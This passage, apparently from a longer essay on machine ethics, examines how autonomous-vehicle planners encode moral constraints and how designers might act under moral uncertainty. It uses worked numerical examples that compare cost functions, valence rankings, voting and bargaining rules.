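The designer still has to decide how to measure a violation. One method adds a penalty of 1,000 for every person whose risk is above 30%. Another multiplies 1,000 by the amount of each person's risk above 30%, so each pedestrian at 40% adds 100. The table compares both methods with the simpler fix of ignoring the 30% limit when no option meets it.

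| Repair | A: brake | B: pavement | C: wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the bar | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | B |
| Charge 1,000 per person above it | 3,001.2 | 1,000.7 | 1,000.9 | B |
| Charge 1,000 times the excess risk | 301.2 | 400.7 | 600.9 | A |

All three repairs start from the same moral rule, but they don't protect the same people. The choice between the last two determines whether the car drives at the bystander, yet an engineer could easily treat it as a technical detail.

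A soft constraint also adds up excess risk across people. With thirty pedestrians in the lane, each at 40%, the last method gives braking a score of 3,012 and the pavement 400.7, so the car swerves onto the pavement. The program's choice now depends on how many people are at risk, even if its designer adopted the bar because nobody should bear a large risk for the sake of greater numbers. Penalizing only the worst-off person's excess risk would avoid this, since braking would then score 112 and the pavement's score would not change.

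### Weighing several principles of risk

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich handle infeasible cases by having their planner sort manoeuvres into four levels of validity. A manoeuvre that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the car always chooses from the highest level that contains any manoeuvre. For example, it may not squeeze past a cyclist if it can stay behind. If no manoeuvre is fully valid, the planner ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk.

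The risk part of the cost function is

w₁T + w₂E + w₃M − w₁R

where T is the average risk per person, E is the average difference in risk between two people, and M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. R is the discount for people responsible for the danger. T is a utilitarian measure, E stands for equality, and M comes from John Rawls's concern for the worst-off.

We can apply the formula to the pavement example by treating the figures as the harm from a collision that is certain to happen. The table sets the three weights at 1 and leaves out responsibility.

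| Option | T: average risk | E: average difference | M: greatest harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| B: swerve onto the pavement | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| C: swerve into a wall | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.44 |

The car brakes. If the designer raised the weight on average risk above 3.4, it would swerve onto the pavement. The pavement does better than the wall on all three measures, so no set of weights would make the car prefer the wall. The formula has no term for whether a person is uninvolved. The planner does assign motorised road users a little responsibility for the danger they bring into traffic, but with equal weights, even discounting the passenger completely would only lower the wall's total to 1.26. Designers would have to add something to protect the bystander, such as a lower validity level for manoeuvres that leave the road.

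The equality term has a stranger effect. Imagine a fourth manoeuvre that puts all five people at 40%, whereas braking puts only the three pedestrians at 40%. T rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but E falls from 0.24 to zero and M stays at 0.40. The total is 0.80, lower than braking's 0.88, so the car would endanger the bystander and the passenger as well, without making anybody safer. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention a published comment objecting that some of the Munich planner's principles can directly oppose each other, as they clearly do here.

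Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations. Among the 100 highest predicted risks for each group, the car's own risks were similar to those under the selfish planner, so lowering the predicted risk to others seems to have added little risk for its passengers. The simulations could not show that equal weights are right, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave that question to a social consensus among road users.

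More recent planners keep a risk cost but change how it enters the program. Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that the Munich planner estimates risk only from its own car's viewpoint. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may have calculated that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know that. Their 2026 planner therefore averages the car's estimate of its own risk with the risk as others would see it. In one simulated merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. Using a simple average is also a moral choice, because it counts the car's own risk as much as the average risk to the others.

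Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, turn a risk cost of the Munich kind into a constraint. Their program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, J, for driving well, while keeping the expected total risk, D, below a limit, η. Training looks for the policy that maximises

J − λ(D − η)

and adjusts λ as it goes. When the risk is above the limit, λ rises and risk becomes more expensive. When the risk is below the limit, λ falls. So people choose the limit, and training finds the price that keeps the car within it. In tests on recorded traffic, the program reduced risk compared with other methods and still drove well.

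This constraint limits an average, so it is very different from a moral constraint on how the car may treat a person. If the limit is 0.01 per drive, a car could expose a bystander to a risk of 0.7 on one drive in a hundred and still comply, as long as its risk on the other drives averaged no more than about 0.003.

### Ranking people's claims

A designer can also avoid adding up principles by ranking the people involved. Evans, de Moura and colleagues developed the Ethical Valence Theory for this purpose in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Under this theory, everyone on the road has a claim not to be hurt, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a valence, which reflects how important the public thinks it is to protect someone like them. One possible ranking puts children on foot first, old people on foot second and adult passengers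 last.

The car then needs a moral profile, a rule for conflicts between its passengers and everyone else. Under "risk-averse altruism", it protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so would put its passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless doing so would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk. A risk counts as severe if the collision would change a person's speed by more than a set limit. The limit is about 25 km/h for a pedestrian and 28 km/h for someone in a car that crashes head-on.

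In a simulation by Evans and colleagues, a car carrying a child and two adults must hit an oncoming car, a child on foot or a wall.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | hits the child | hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | hits the wall | hits the child |

At 27 km/h, neither hitting the wall nor hitting the child exceeds the limit, so each profile protects the people it favours. At 54 km/h, both exceed it, and the outcomes reverse. The altruistic car hits the child because it cannot put its passengers at severe risk, while the egoistic car hits the wall because it cannot put the child at severe risk. An owner who chose the altruistic profile to protect children would therefore get a car that runs over a child at the higher speed, when the child most needs protection. This is what the designers specified, but few people would guess it from the profiles' names.

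In the pavement example, threshold egoism sends the car into the wall, because both alternatives put someone on foot at severe risk. Risk-averse altruism excludes the wall. If everyone is an adult, it then apparently favours the pavement, because groups with more highly ranked members take precedence. This fits poorly with the theory's own ban on adding up different people's claims.

Evans and colleagues describe the result as something like a pluralist act consequentialism constrained by contractualism, from which they take the idea that only individuals' complaints count. They acknowledge that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejects any distinction by age. They suggest that a ranking by type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian, might be acceptable instead, which would remove the distinction that put the child first.

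### Learning priorities from cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped write the early advice programs Jeremy and W.D. They use W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, a duty that binds us unless another duty overrides it. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty wins. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they try to learn such a formula from cases on which ethicists agree.

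In their main example, a patient refuses medication, and a care robot must decide whether to tell a nurse. The program scores each action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty. Telling the nurse might score +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting the patient's autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2). If ethicists agree that the robot should tell the nurse, the program records that a gain of 2 in preventing harm can outweigh a loss of 2 in autonomy.

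From a set of such cases, the program infers the most general rule that fits them all. The rule it found says that the robot should notify the nurse if at least one of these conditions holds:

- notifying does better on preventing harm by at least 1;
- notifying does better on benefit by at least 3;
- notifying does worse by no more than 1 on preventing harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

Suppose the drug would only make the patient slightly more comfortable, so notifying scores 0 on preventing harm, +1 on benefit and −2 on autonomy compared with keeping quiet. None of the conditions holds, so the robot respects the refusal. But if notifying scores just 1 higher on preventing harm, the first condition holds and the robot notifies, however much autonomy the patient loses. The method started with duties that we have to weigh against each other, but it ends up giving something close to strict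 priority to preventing harm.

The rule also applies to cases that the ethicists never discussed, where it can go wrong. Taken literally, the last condition requires the robot to notify the nurse even when this is worse on every duty, by 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy. Such a case may never come up with medication, but it shows that a rule can fit every example and still give absurd results in other cases.

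Anderson and Anderson prototyped the method on Nao, a small humanoid robot. They also developed an "Ethical Turing Test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers match those of an ethicist facing the same dilemmas. They argue that where ethicists can't reach a consensus, it would be unwise to let autonomous machines operate at all. This condition is demanding for cars, because ethicists may well agree about how much room to give a cyclist, but they disagree about the pavement example. In that case, the method has no agreed answer from which it could learn to protect the bystander.

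In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on the preferences of people who had not studied ethical theory. The car could stay in its lane, swerve left or swerve right. Their system includes an optional "Kantian" term, which subtracts 100 from the reward for any swerve that injures a pedestrian. They chose 100 because it is larger than any reward the car could earn, so the system implements a supposedly categorical ban as a large penalty.

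In the main experiment, that term was switched off, and a model of which outcomes people preferred carried 70% of the weight in the reward. The car was supposed to minimise casualties but did so in only 42.5% of the test scenarios, whereas a car that always swerved left would have been right about half the time. The trained car sacrificed itself in roughly half the scenarios because the human judges had rewarded self-sacrifice. Mbrice and colleagues suggest that such training teaches ethics as humans practise it, but their judges were two people from a college, so the experiment mainly shows that a car can learn the priorities of whoever trains it.

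### Whether one ranking unifies the theories

When a planner turns a constraint into a cost, it seems to treat a nonconsequentialist's objection as one more consequence. Some philosophers think we can do the same with moral theories. Their method, consequentialising, takes whatever is relevant to an act's rightness under a theory and makes it part of the outcome. Suppose a theory forbids a surgeon to kill one patient to save five. We can say that an outcome in which the surgeon has killed someone is worse, from the surgeon's point of view, than one in which five patients have died of organ failure. The surgeon then does the right thing by choosing the best outcome. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have both defended the claim that we can restate any plausible moral theory this way, as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome.

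The phrase "from the surgeon's point of view" matters because a ranking shared by all agents can require one of them to kill in order to prevent more killings. Suppose a driverless car can stop two other cars from each killing a bystander, but only by killing a third bystander itself. If the car counts every such death as 3, killing one person scores 3 and refraining scores 6, so the car kills. A believer in constraints would say it must refrain. We can get that answer by counting a death as 3 only when this car causes it, and as 1 otherwise. Killing still scores 3, but refraining now scores 2. Each of the other cars would need its own ranking, in which the deaths it causes count for more. Dreier and Portmore accept rankings that differ from agent to agent.

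In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown objects that if every theory counts as consequentialist, calling a theory consequentialist tells us nothing about it. Brown argues that a consequentialist theory must meet three conditions, and that some theories fail each of them.

The first condition is that everyone has the same ranking, which rules out the version in which each car gives more weight to its own killings. This matters in practice because a manufacturer has to decide whether each car should minimise its own violations or those of the whole fleet.

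Brown also requires that at least one action is always permissible. Some nonconsequentialists believe in dilemmas in which whatever we do is wrong. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to put a person at more than a 30% risk of death would consider the pavement example such a dilemma. A ranking of three options always has a top, so a planner with a soft constraint returns an option and treats it like any other top-ranked manoeuvre. The car needs an option to carry out, but the program doesn't record the judgement that every option was wrong. A manufacturer that shared this judgement might want the car to record the violation, so that people could apologise and compensate the victim.

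The remaining condition, roughly, is that adding an option should not reverse the order of the others. Kamm has defended a view that seems to break it. It may be wrong to push a man into the path of a trolley to stop it, even if he would only lose a leg. But if we could also permissibly turn the trolley so that it killed the same man, Kamm thinks we may push him instead, since he would rather lose a leg than his life. Doing nothing then has to rank above pushing when those are the only two options, but pushing has to rank at least as high as doing nothing once turning the trolley is also possible, and no single ranking can do both. A defender of consequentialising could treat "he loses a leg when we could have killed him" as a different outcome from "he loses a leg". This restores the ranking, but a ranking that depends on which other options were available no longer measures only how good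 the results are.

A cost function is also less flexible than a ranking, since it has to produce numbers. Take a rule that first minimises the risk to the bystander and counts other deaths only to break ties. Suppose one manoeuvre lowers the bystander's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points but adds 0.5 expected deaths among other people. To follow the rule, a planner with a single weight would need to give the bystander's death more than 500 times the weight of any other death. If the difference in risk were 0.01 points, it would need more than 5,000 times the weight. No finite weight works in every case, so the program would have to compare the options in two stages.

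Even when the two theories give the same verdicts, their explanations differ. A consequentialist might give the bystander a weight of 1.3 because people would otherwise be afraid to walk on pavements. A nonconsequentialist might choose the same weight because the bystander has a stronger claim not to be hit. If researchers found that people would not be afraid without the extra weight, the consequentialist would have to lower it, but the nonconsequentialist would not. A program can therefore represent both theories for the crashes it covers while its designers still disagree about why it is right and how to revise it.

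In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) combine elements of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism in a framework called Augmented Utilitarianism. They describe it as non-normative and base it on moral psychology and neuroscience. That is a reasonable way to model how people judge, but it doesn't settle whether a car should follow those judgements.

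### Who has to defend the weights

The moral theories don't supply the numbers. Nothing in the idea of a constraint implies that a bystander's death should count as 1.3 deaths, and utilitarianism doesn't specify how much weight to give equality. In the systems above, the numbers come from designers' defaults, a training process, cases that ethicists agreed on, or two people's preferences. Designers could also derive them from their credences in the theories, or from surveys. Whatever the source, somebody has to justify a decision, even if it is only the choice of whom to ask.

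Choosing equal weights is still a decision, because their effect depends on the units. The Munich formula averages risk over everyone present. If it added the risks instead, the first column for the pavement example would contain 1.2, 0.7 and 0.9. With equal weights, braking would then total 1.84 and the pavement 1.68, so the car would drive at the bystander. Neither averaging nor adding is obviously more neutral.

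Poszler's *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024) includes a later decision model for driverless cars, which combines ethically grounded principles with socially shared ones. It also lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition. Such a list is useful because it lets people outside the company see which decisions engineers would otherwise make alone. Publishing the weights would help less, since few people could tell what a weight of 3.4 on average risk would do.

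A manufacturer could instead publish the points at which the car's choice changes. With no wall to hit, a car that counts a bystander's death as 1.3 deaths will drive onto the pavement to save three pedestrians but not two. With two, braking scores 0.8 and driving onto the pavement scores 0.91, so it brakes. A pedestrian or a legislator can object to that threshold without reading any code, and the manufacturer would have to explain why saving three lives is enough to justify driving onto the pavement.

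## Deciding while unsure which theory is right

A design team could also set the weights according to how likely it thinks each moral theory is to be right. Suppose that, after reading the arguments about the bystander, the team thinks the car should probably just minimise expected deaths, but that someone on a pavement may have a stronger claim not to be hit. The team could know every fact about the crash and still not know what the car ought to do. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty.

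Catholic theologians were debating how to act under moral uncertainty by the 16th century, but modern philosophers neglected the problem until recently. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) sets out the framework that most work on machines now uses. The decision-maker gives each theory a credence, and the credences add up to 1. The decision-maker then assesses the options under each theory by their choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. A further rule turns the credences and assessments into a choice.

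### The favourite theory and the weighted average

Suppose the team has credence 0.6 in harm minimisation and 0.4 in a second theory, the bystander theory, which also counts expected deaths but adds a penalty of K deaths for each bystander killed. The pavement option has a 70% risk of killing the bystander, so its expected penalty is 0.7K.

| Option | Harm minimisation (0.6) | Bystander theory (0.4) | Weighted average |
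|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| B: swerve onto the pavement | −0.7 | −0.7 − 0.7K | −0.7 − 0.28K |
| C: swerve into a wall | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. Here that is harm minimisation, so the car swerves onto the pavement. It would swerve even if K were 1,000, because the rule ignores how bad the choice is under the other theory.

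The rule's answer also depends on how the team divides up the theories. If the team splits its 0.6 evenly between a version of harm minimisation that counts only deaths and one that also counts injuries, each version has 0.3. The bystander theory then has the highest credence and, if K is large, the car hits the wall, even though the team hasn't changed its mind about the bystander. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which someone has credence 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.08 in each of ten deontological theories. All ten recommend the same option, but under the rule the person has to follow utilitarianism.

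The most popular alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The team multiplies each theory's score for an option by its credence in that theory, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. The wall has the higher total when 0.28K is greater than 0.2, or K is above about 0.71. If K is between about 0.29 and 0.71, the wall scores higher under the bystander theory alone, but the pavement has the higher total because the team has doubts about that theory.

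This gives the same choices as counting the bystander's death as 1 + 0.4K deaths, so a planner could store the result as a fixed weight. But the team can explain this weight and knows when to revise it. If new arguments halved the team's credence in the bystander theory, the weight would fall to 1 + 0.2K.

Defenders of the rule point out that we already treat uncertainty about facts this way. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of a walker who packs waterproofs because it might rain, which can be the right decision even if the day stays dry. Likewise, a car should allow for a 40% chance that somebody is standing behind a parked van, and perhaps its designers should also allow for a 40% chance that the bystander has a special moral claim.

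Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think the analogy with gambling is weaker than it looks, because a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, while two moral theories may have no common unit. They treat this as a reason to consider other rules, not as a decisive objection to this one.

### When one theory has an absolute constraint

The weighted average can also give an unlikely theory far too much influence. If the team's credence in the bystander theory were only 0.01, the car would still choose the wall for any K above about 29. With a credence of one in a million, K would have to be above about 286,000. An absolute constraint against killing bystanders corresponds to an infinite K, so it rules out the pavement at any credence above zero, even if the team is 99.9999% sure of harm minimisation.

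Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. It gets worse if the team gives credence to more than one absolute theory. Suppose it has credence 0.98 in harm minimisation, 0.01 in a theory that absolutely forbids killing bystanders, and 0.01 in one that absolutely forbids a car from sacrificing its own passenger. The pavement and the wall both score minus infinity, so the car brakes, which is the worst option under harm minimisation. If the team also gave any credence to an absolute ban on hitting pedestrians, all three options would score minus infinity and the rule could not compare them.

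The team could avoid this by giving absolute theories no credence, but that would be hard to justify when serious philosophers hold them. It could also use a large finite penalty, such as a K of 20, and the absolute theory would no longer prevail at a credence of 0.01. But someone who believes in an absolute constraint denies that any finite penalty is large enough, so the team would be replacing the theory with a milder one.

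### Votes and bargains

Voting limits the influence of an extreme theory. MacAskill and colleagues suggest the Borda count for theories that only rank the options. With three options, the one a theory ranks first gets 3 points, the second 2 and the last 1, and the team weights the points by its credence in each theory. If K is 10, harm minimisation ranks the pavement first, the wall second and braking last, while the bystander theory ranks the wall first, braking second and the pavement last. The wall gets 2.4 points, the pavement 2.2 and braking 1.4.

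Now suppose the brakes fail. Both theories already preferred the wall to braking, so losing that option should make no difference. But with two options left, the pavement gets 1.6 points and the wall 1.4, so the car drives at the bystander.

Variance voting keeps more of the information in the scores. It rescales the theories' scores to have the same spread, then averages them, weighted by credence. If we rescale within this one crash, making an extreme theory more extreme gives it almost no extra influence. A bystander theory with a K of 10 needs a credence of about 31% to send the car into the wall, and one with a K of a million needs almost exactly the same.

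Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider bargaining instead. They imagine that each theory is a party to a negotiation and has a fallback score, which it gets if the talks fail. The standard solution picks the option, or the lottery between options, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^0.6 × (u₂ − d₂)^0.4

where u₁ and u₂ are the theories' scores, d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks, and the exponents are the credences. Changing a theory's units doesn't affect the result. If only two options are available, the theories disagree, and each theory's fallback is the option it likes less, the solution is a lottery in proportion to the credences. With the brakes out of action, the car would swerve onto the pavement with probability 0.6 and into the wall with probability 0.4.

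The team has to choose the fallbacks, though, and that choice can change the outcome. Suppose the brakes work. The team could ignore braking when setting the fallbacks, since both theories rank it below the wall, and the result would again be the 60–40 lottery. Or it could set each theory's fallback at its worst score among all three options. Harm minimisation's fallback then drops to −1.2, so it has more to gain from a deal. This weakens its bargaining position, and the car hits the wall every time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider both kinds of fallback reasonably natural. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

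The table compares the rules when K is 10 and the brakes work. For bargaining, it ignores braking when setting the fallbacks.

| Rule | Credences 0.6 and 0.4 | Credences 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | pavement | pavement |
| Expected choiceworthiness | wall | wall |
| Borda count | wall | pavement |
| Variance voting | wall | pavement |
| Bargaining | pavement 60%, wall 40% | pavement 90%, wall 10% |

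Lotteries suit some decisions better than others. Kaczmarek and colleagues start with donations, where someone torn between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens can divide the money in proportion to their credences. Pushing a man called George in front of a trolley can't be divided this way. Dangling only his legs over the track, so that he survives, would still fully violate his right. Similarly, a car that steered between the pavement and the wall might hit both the bystander and the wall. A lottery avoids this, but someone who thinks it is wrong to drive at the bystander is unlikely to think that a 60% chance of doing so is 40% acceptable.

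### Machines that act on several theories

Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied these ideas to driverless cars in a 2017 chapter of *Robot Ethics 2.0*. They argued that programmers who cannot settle which moral theory is right should weigh each theory's verdict by their credence in it. The same year, Kyle Bogosian proposed using MacAskill's framework to design AI systems that are fundamentally uncertain about morality.

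*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes agents that learn by trial and error to act on more than one moral theory. The agents moved around a grid in which a trolley advanced one square at a time towards a group of people. An agent could stand on a switch to divert the trolley or, in some versions, push a large man onto the track. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory to influence the agent's choices in proportion to its credence, whatever its units.

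The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes to use for or against actions, and weights the votes by credence. A separate learning program casts each theory's votes. In a single trolley problem, both programs used their whole budget on their theory's preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row on one budget, the programs saved some votes if little was at stake in the first, and the number of people began to affect the result.

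Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one problem, the agent could push the large man, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The following shows each action's score under each theory, where X is the number of people on the main track.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

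Diverting the trolley looks like a good compromise when X is large and the credences are close. Variance voting chose it, but Nash voting almost never did, because it was not the top-ranked option under either theory.

Variance voting has the same weakness that appeared when the car's brakes failed. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. It was never the best action under either theory, but adding it made the agent leave the trolley alone in many cases where it would otherwise have pulled the switch. If scores are rescaled within a single crash with five people on the main track, deontology needs a credence above 50% to stop the agent pulling the switch without the doomsday action, but only about 11% with it. Doomsday accounts for most of the spread in utilitarianism's scores, so rescaling leaves little difference between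 its scores for the other two actions.

This matters for a real car, since most of the manoeuvres its planner considers are bad. If the car used variance voting, adding a few paths that nobody would choose could change whom it hit. A better voting system can't fully solve such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting system can meet three reasonable conditions at once: no single theory always dictates the result, the system never chooses an option if every theory prefers some other option to it, and adding an option that the system doesn't choose never changes its choice. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore expect different methods to suit different problems.

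Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues, in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the experiments to people crossing the road illegally and to animals. They added a third theory, justice, which penalises harm to people crossing legally, and found that variance voting worked better than Nash voting. They chose the penalties by hand. Their version of justice sets a penalty of 2 points for pushing someone and 0.5 for lying, while their version of deontology sets penalties of 4 and 0.5. Rescaling would not remove these choices, because it changes a theory's units but not how much worse pushing is than lying under that theory.

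Some machines weigh the theories differently in different situations. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a robot in a burning hospital that can reach only one of two rooms. One contains an unconscious patient, and the other insulin that could save many people if a military blockade continues. The designers have credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, but the robot has too little time to predict well whether the blockade will continue. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when the robot assesses the insulin room. After rescaling, the credences for that room are 0.13 in utilitarianism and 0.87 in deontology.

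This method can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In another version, two kinds of utilitarianism both score the insulin room higher, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. But their credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room. The totals are 2.2 for the insulin room and 2.61 for the patient's room, so the robot goes to the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they argue that the result isn't necessarily a fault. It is still hard to explain why the robot should choose the option that all its theories rank lower. A hurried prediction about a blockade is uncertain about the facts, so it would be more natural to lower the robot's confidence in the utilitarian score than to treat utilitarianism as less likely to be true.

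A planner can also rank the theories instead of averaging. In the system that *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes, people set the ranking, and a lower theory matters only when the higher ones leave a choice open. In its example, utilitarianism favours stealing insulin that somebody needs, while an absolute theory favours waiting. If harm minimisation had priority in the pavement example, the car would swerve onto the pavement. The bystander theory would matter only if two options had exactly the same expected number of deaths, which would almost never happen with estimates that run to several decimal places. Theories can also share a rank, but the planner then needs another method to choose between them.

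### Whether the theories share a scale

The pavement example makes the weighted average look easier than it is, because K is a number of deaths and both theories agree about what a death in the road counts for. If K is 0.5, the weighted average favours the pavement, at −0.84 against −0.9 for the wall. If we multiplied all the bystander theory's scores by 10, it would still rank the options in the same order, with the gaps in the same proportions. But the pavement's average would be −4.62 and the wall's −4.14, so the car would hit the wall. Any multiplier above 2 has this effect. Without a way to compare the theories' units, we can't use the weighted average to decide what the car should do.

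One reply is that some theories can be compared even if others can't. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for classes of theories that share principles strong enough to provide a common measure. The two theories in the pavement example are good candidates because they disagree only about the bystander. It is much harder to see how to compare either with Hooker and Kim's generalisation test, which an action plan either passes or fails.

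MacAskill and colleagues therefore maximise expected choiceworthiness where the theories give a well-defined expected value, and use other rules where they don't. This is sensible, but van de Poel objects that even the Borda count assumes some comparability, because it adds one theory's points to another's.

Rules that avoid comparing theories' scores face a different problem over time. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that My Favourite Theory can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person believes might be true. This could happen to a company that reviews its cars' program each year. In the first year, its favourite theory is harm minimisation, and it makes a choice that is 1 point better than the alternative under that theory but 10 points worse under the bystander theory. By the next year, it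 finds the bystander theory slightly more plausible, and it makes a choice that is 1 point better under the bystander theory but 10 points worse under harm minimisation. Under each theory, the two choices together are 9 points worse than the opposite pair. Gustafsson shows that the Borda count and variance normalisation have the same problem. This doesn't prove that the scores are comparable, but it is a disadvantage of rules that don't compare them.

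### Where the credences come from

MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should be at least reasonably unsure about morality, but they mostly leave open how much credence each theory deserves. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's beliefs or a survey to set the credences. They also train their agents with many different credences, so that a designer can change them later without retraining.

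The exact credence sometimes matters very little. If K is 10, the weighted average favours the wall whenever the credence in the bystander theory is above about 3%, so designers with very different credences could agree on what the car should do. If K is 1, the credence has to be above about 29%, and they may well disagree. A team can calculate these thresholds before it argues about the numbers. But when K is 10, the choice depends almost entirely on K, and there is no more agreement on how to set K than on how to set the credences.

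Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, replace the credence in a theory with the share of the population that holds it. A statistical model uses people's choices to sort them into a few groups with different moral preferences, and estimates each group's size and how much its members value each option. The machine then weights each group's values by its size. Having only a few groups keeps the calculation fast enough for a machine that has to decide in a split second. They illustrate this with AI systems that choose transport policies, according to TU Delft, and highlight cases in which a system with several moral groups disagrees with one that uses a single set of preferences.

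The method does not fully solve the problem of comparing scores. The standard version of the model assumes the same amount of random noise in everybody's choices, so a group that answers more consistently gets larger values. Suppose 60% of people belong to a group that chooses the pavement 73% of the time, and 40% belong to a group that chooses the wall 95% of the time. The model gives the first group a preference of about 1.0 for the pavement and the second a preference of about 2.9 for the wall. Weighted by group size, the wall scores about 1.2 and the pavement about 0.6. The second group's larger value may mean that its members feel more strongly, or just that they paid more attention to the questions.

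A theory's share of supporters is also different from its chance of being right. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes solutions that treat people's disagreement as evidence about the moral truth from solutions that look for a fair compromise. Suppose 40% of people hold the bystander theory, but half of them abandon it when a researcher rewords the question. Someone looking for evidence would trust their answers less, while someone looking for a compromise might still think their views deserve an equal say. A designer who uses the survey has to decide whether to treat it as evidence or as a basis for compromise.

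Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate these tasks more carefully. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an option, such as the expected deaths and the penalty for killing a bystander. Uncertainty aggregation combines assessments across possible facts or moral views, as the weighted average does. Social aggregation combines different people's judgements. They argue that social aggregation can't replace moral reasoning, because somebody still has to decide whose judgements count, how to measure them and which procedure to use. A survey about pavements might include people who never ride in cars, and might give their answers extra weight because they bear the risk without the benefit. Someone has to justify those choices on moral grounds, even if all the numbers come from the survey.

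Credences may also leave out part of what the designers are unsure about. They might not know whether getting into a driverless car counts as accepting its risks, or whether the case is about fairness at all. These are partly questions about which theories are relevant, and van de Poel argues that credences in theories don't capture them. Defenders of credences can treat each answer as a separate theory, but the list would soon become very long. Doubt about a rule can also give a team new reasons to make the rule easy to change and to lower the cars' speed near crowded pavements, which would make the hard choice rarer.

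### Whether the choice has only moved up a level

The rules for handling moral uncertainty can conflict as much as the moral theories do. In van de Poel's pandemic example, a government has credence 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory of social justice and 0.2 in libertarianism. Given these same credences, My Favourite Theory and expected choiceworthiness both recommend a full lockdown, while the Borda count and a series of pairwise votes recommend a partial one. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible produces a tie between a full lockdown and no lockdown. A version of maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score under any theory is highest, recommends no lockdown.

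A car's designers could assign credences to these rules too. Suppose they have credence 0.5 in each of My Favourite Theory and expected choiceworthiness. With a K of 10, one sends the car onto the pavement and the other into the wall, so the designers need a further rule to choose between them. At some point they have to stop and use a rule that others reject. Robinson makes a similar point about principles that people would supposedly agree to under ideal conditions, since they can disagree about which conditions are ideal.

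The further rule isn't morally neutral either. The weighted average lets other considerations outweigh a constraint, as some planners do. Someone who believes in constraints might instead respond to uncertainty with another duty, such as a duty not to endanger a person when it is unclear whether doing so is permissible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that both bargaining and expected choiceworthiness assume that every theory handles risk by taking expected values, which not all theories do.

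Some philosophers conclude that we should ignore moral uncertainty. Brian Hedden argues that moral facts, unlike many facts about the world, are in principle accessible to us, and that ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. Van de Poel replies that they may still be inaccessible in practice, even to someone who has tried hard to find them. This seems true of the designers, who have to release a program before philosophers settle the question.

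Van de Poel's more serious objection is about justification. People who impose a risk on others should be able to give the moral reasons for it, and "this option had the highest expected choiceworthiness" sounds like a technocrat's answer. A defender could reply that the procedure itself justifies the choice, as it does in an election, but the losers of an election had a vote, and the people put at risk have no say in the designers' credences. In simple cases the designers can still give a moral reason. If the car hits the wall, they can tell the passenger's family that they thought it fairly likely that people on pavements have special protection, and that killing one would then have been a grave wrong. With ten theories and rescaled scores, the reason would be much harder to state.

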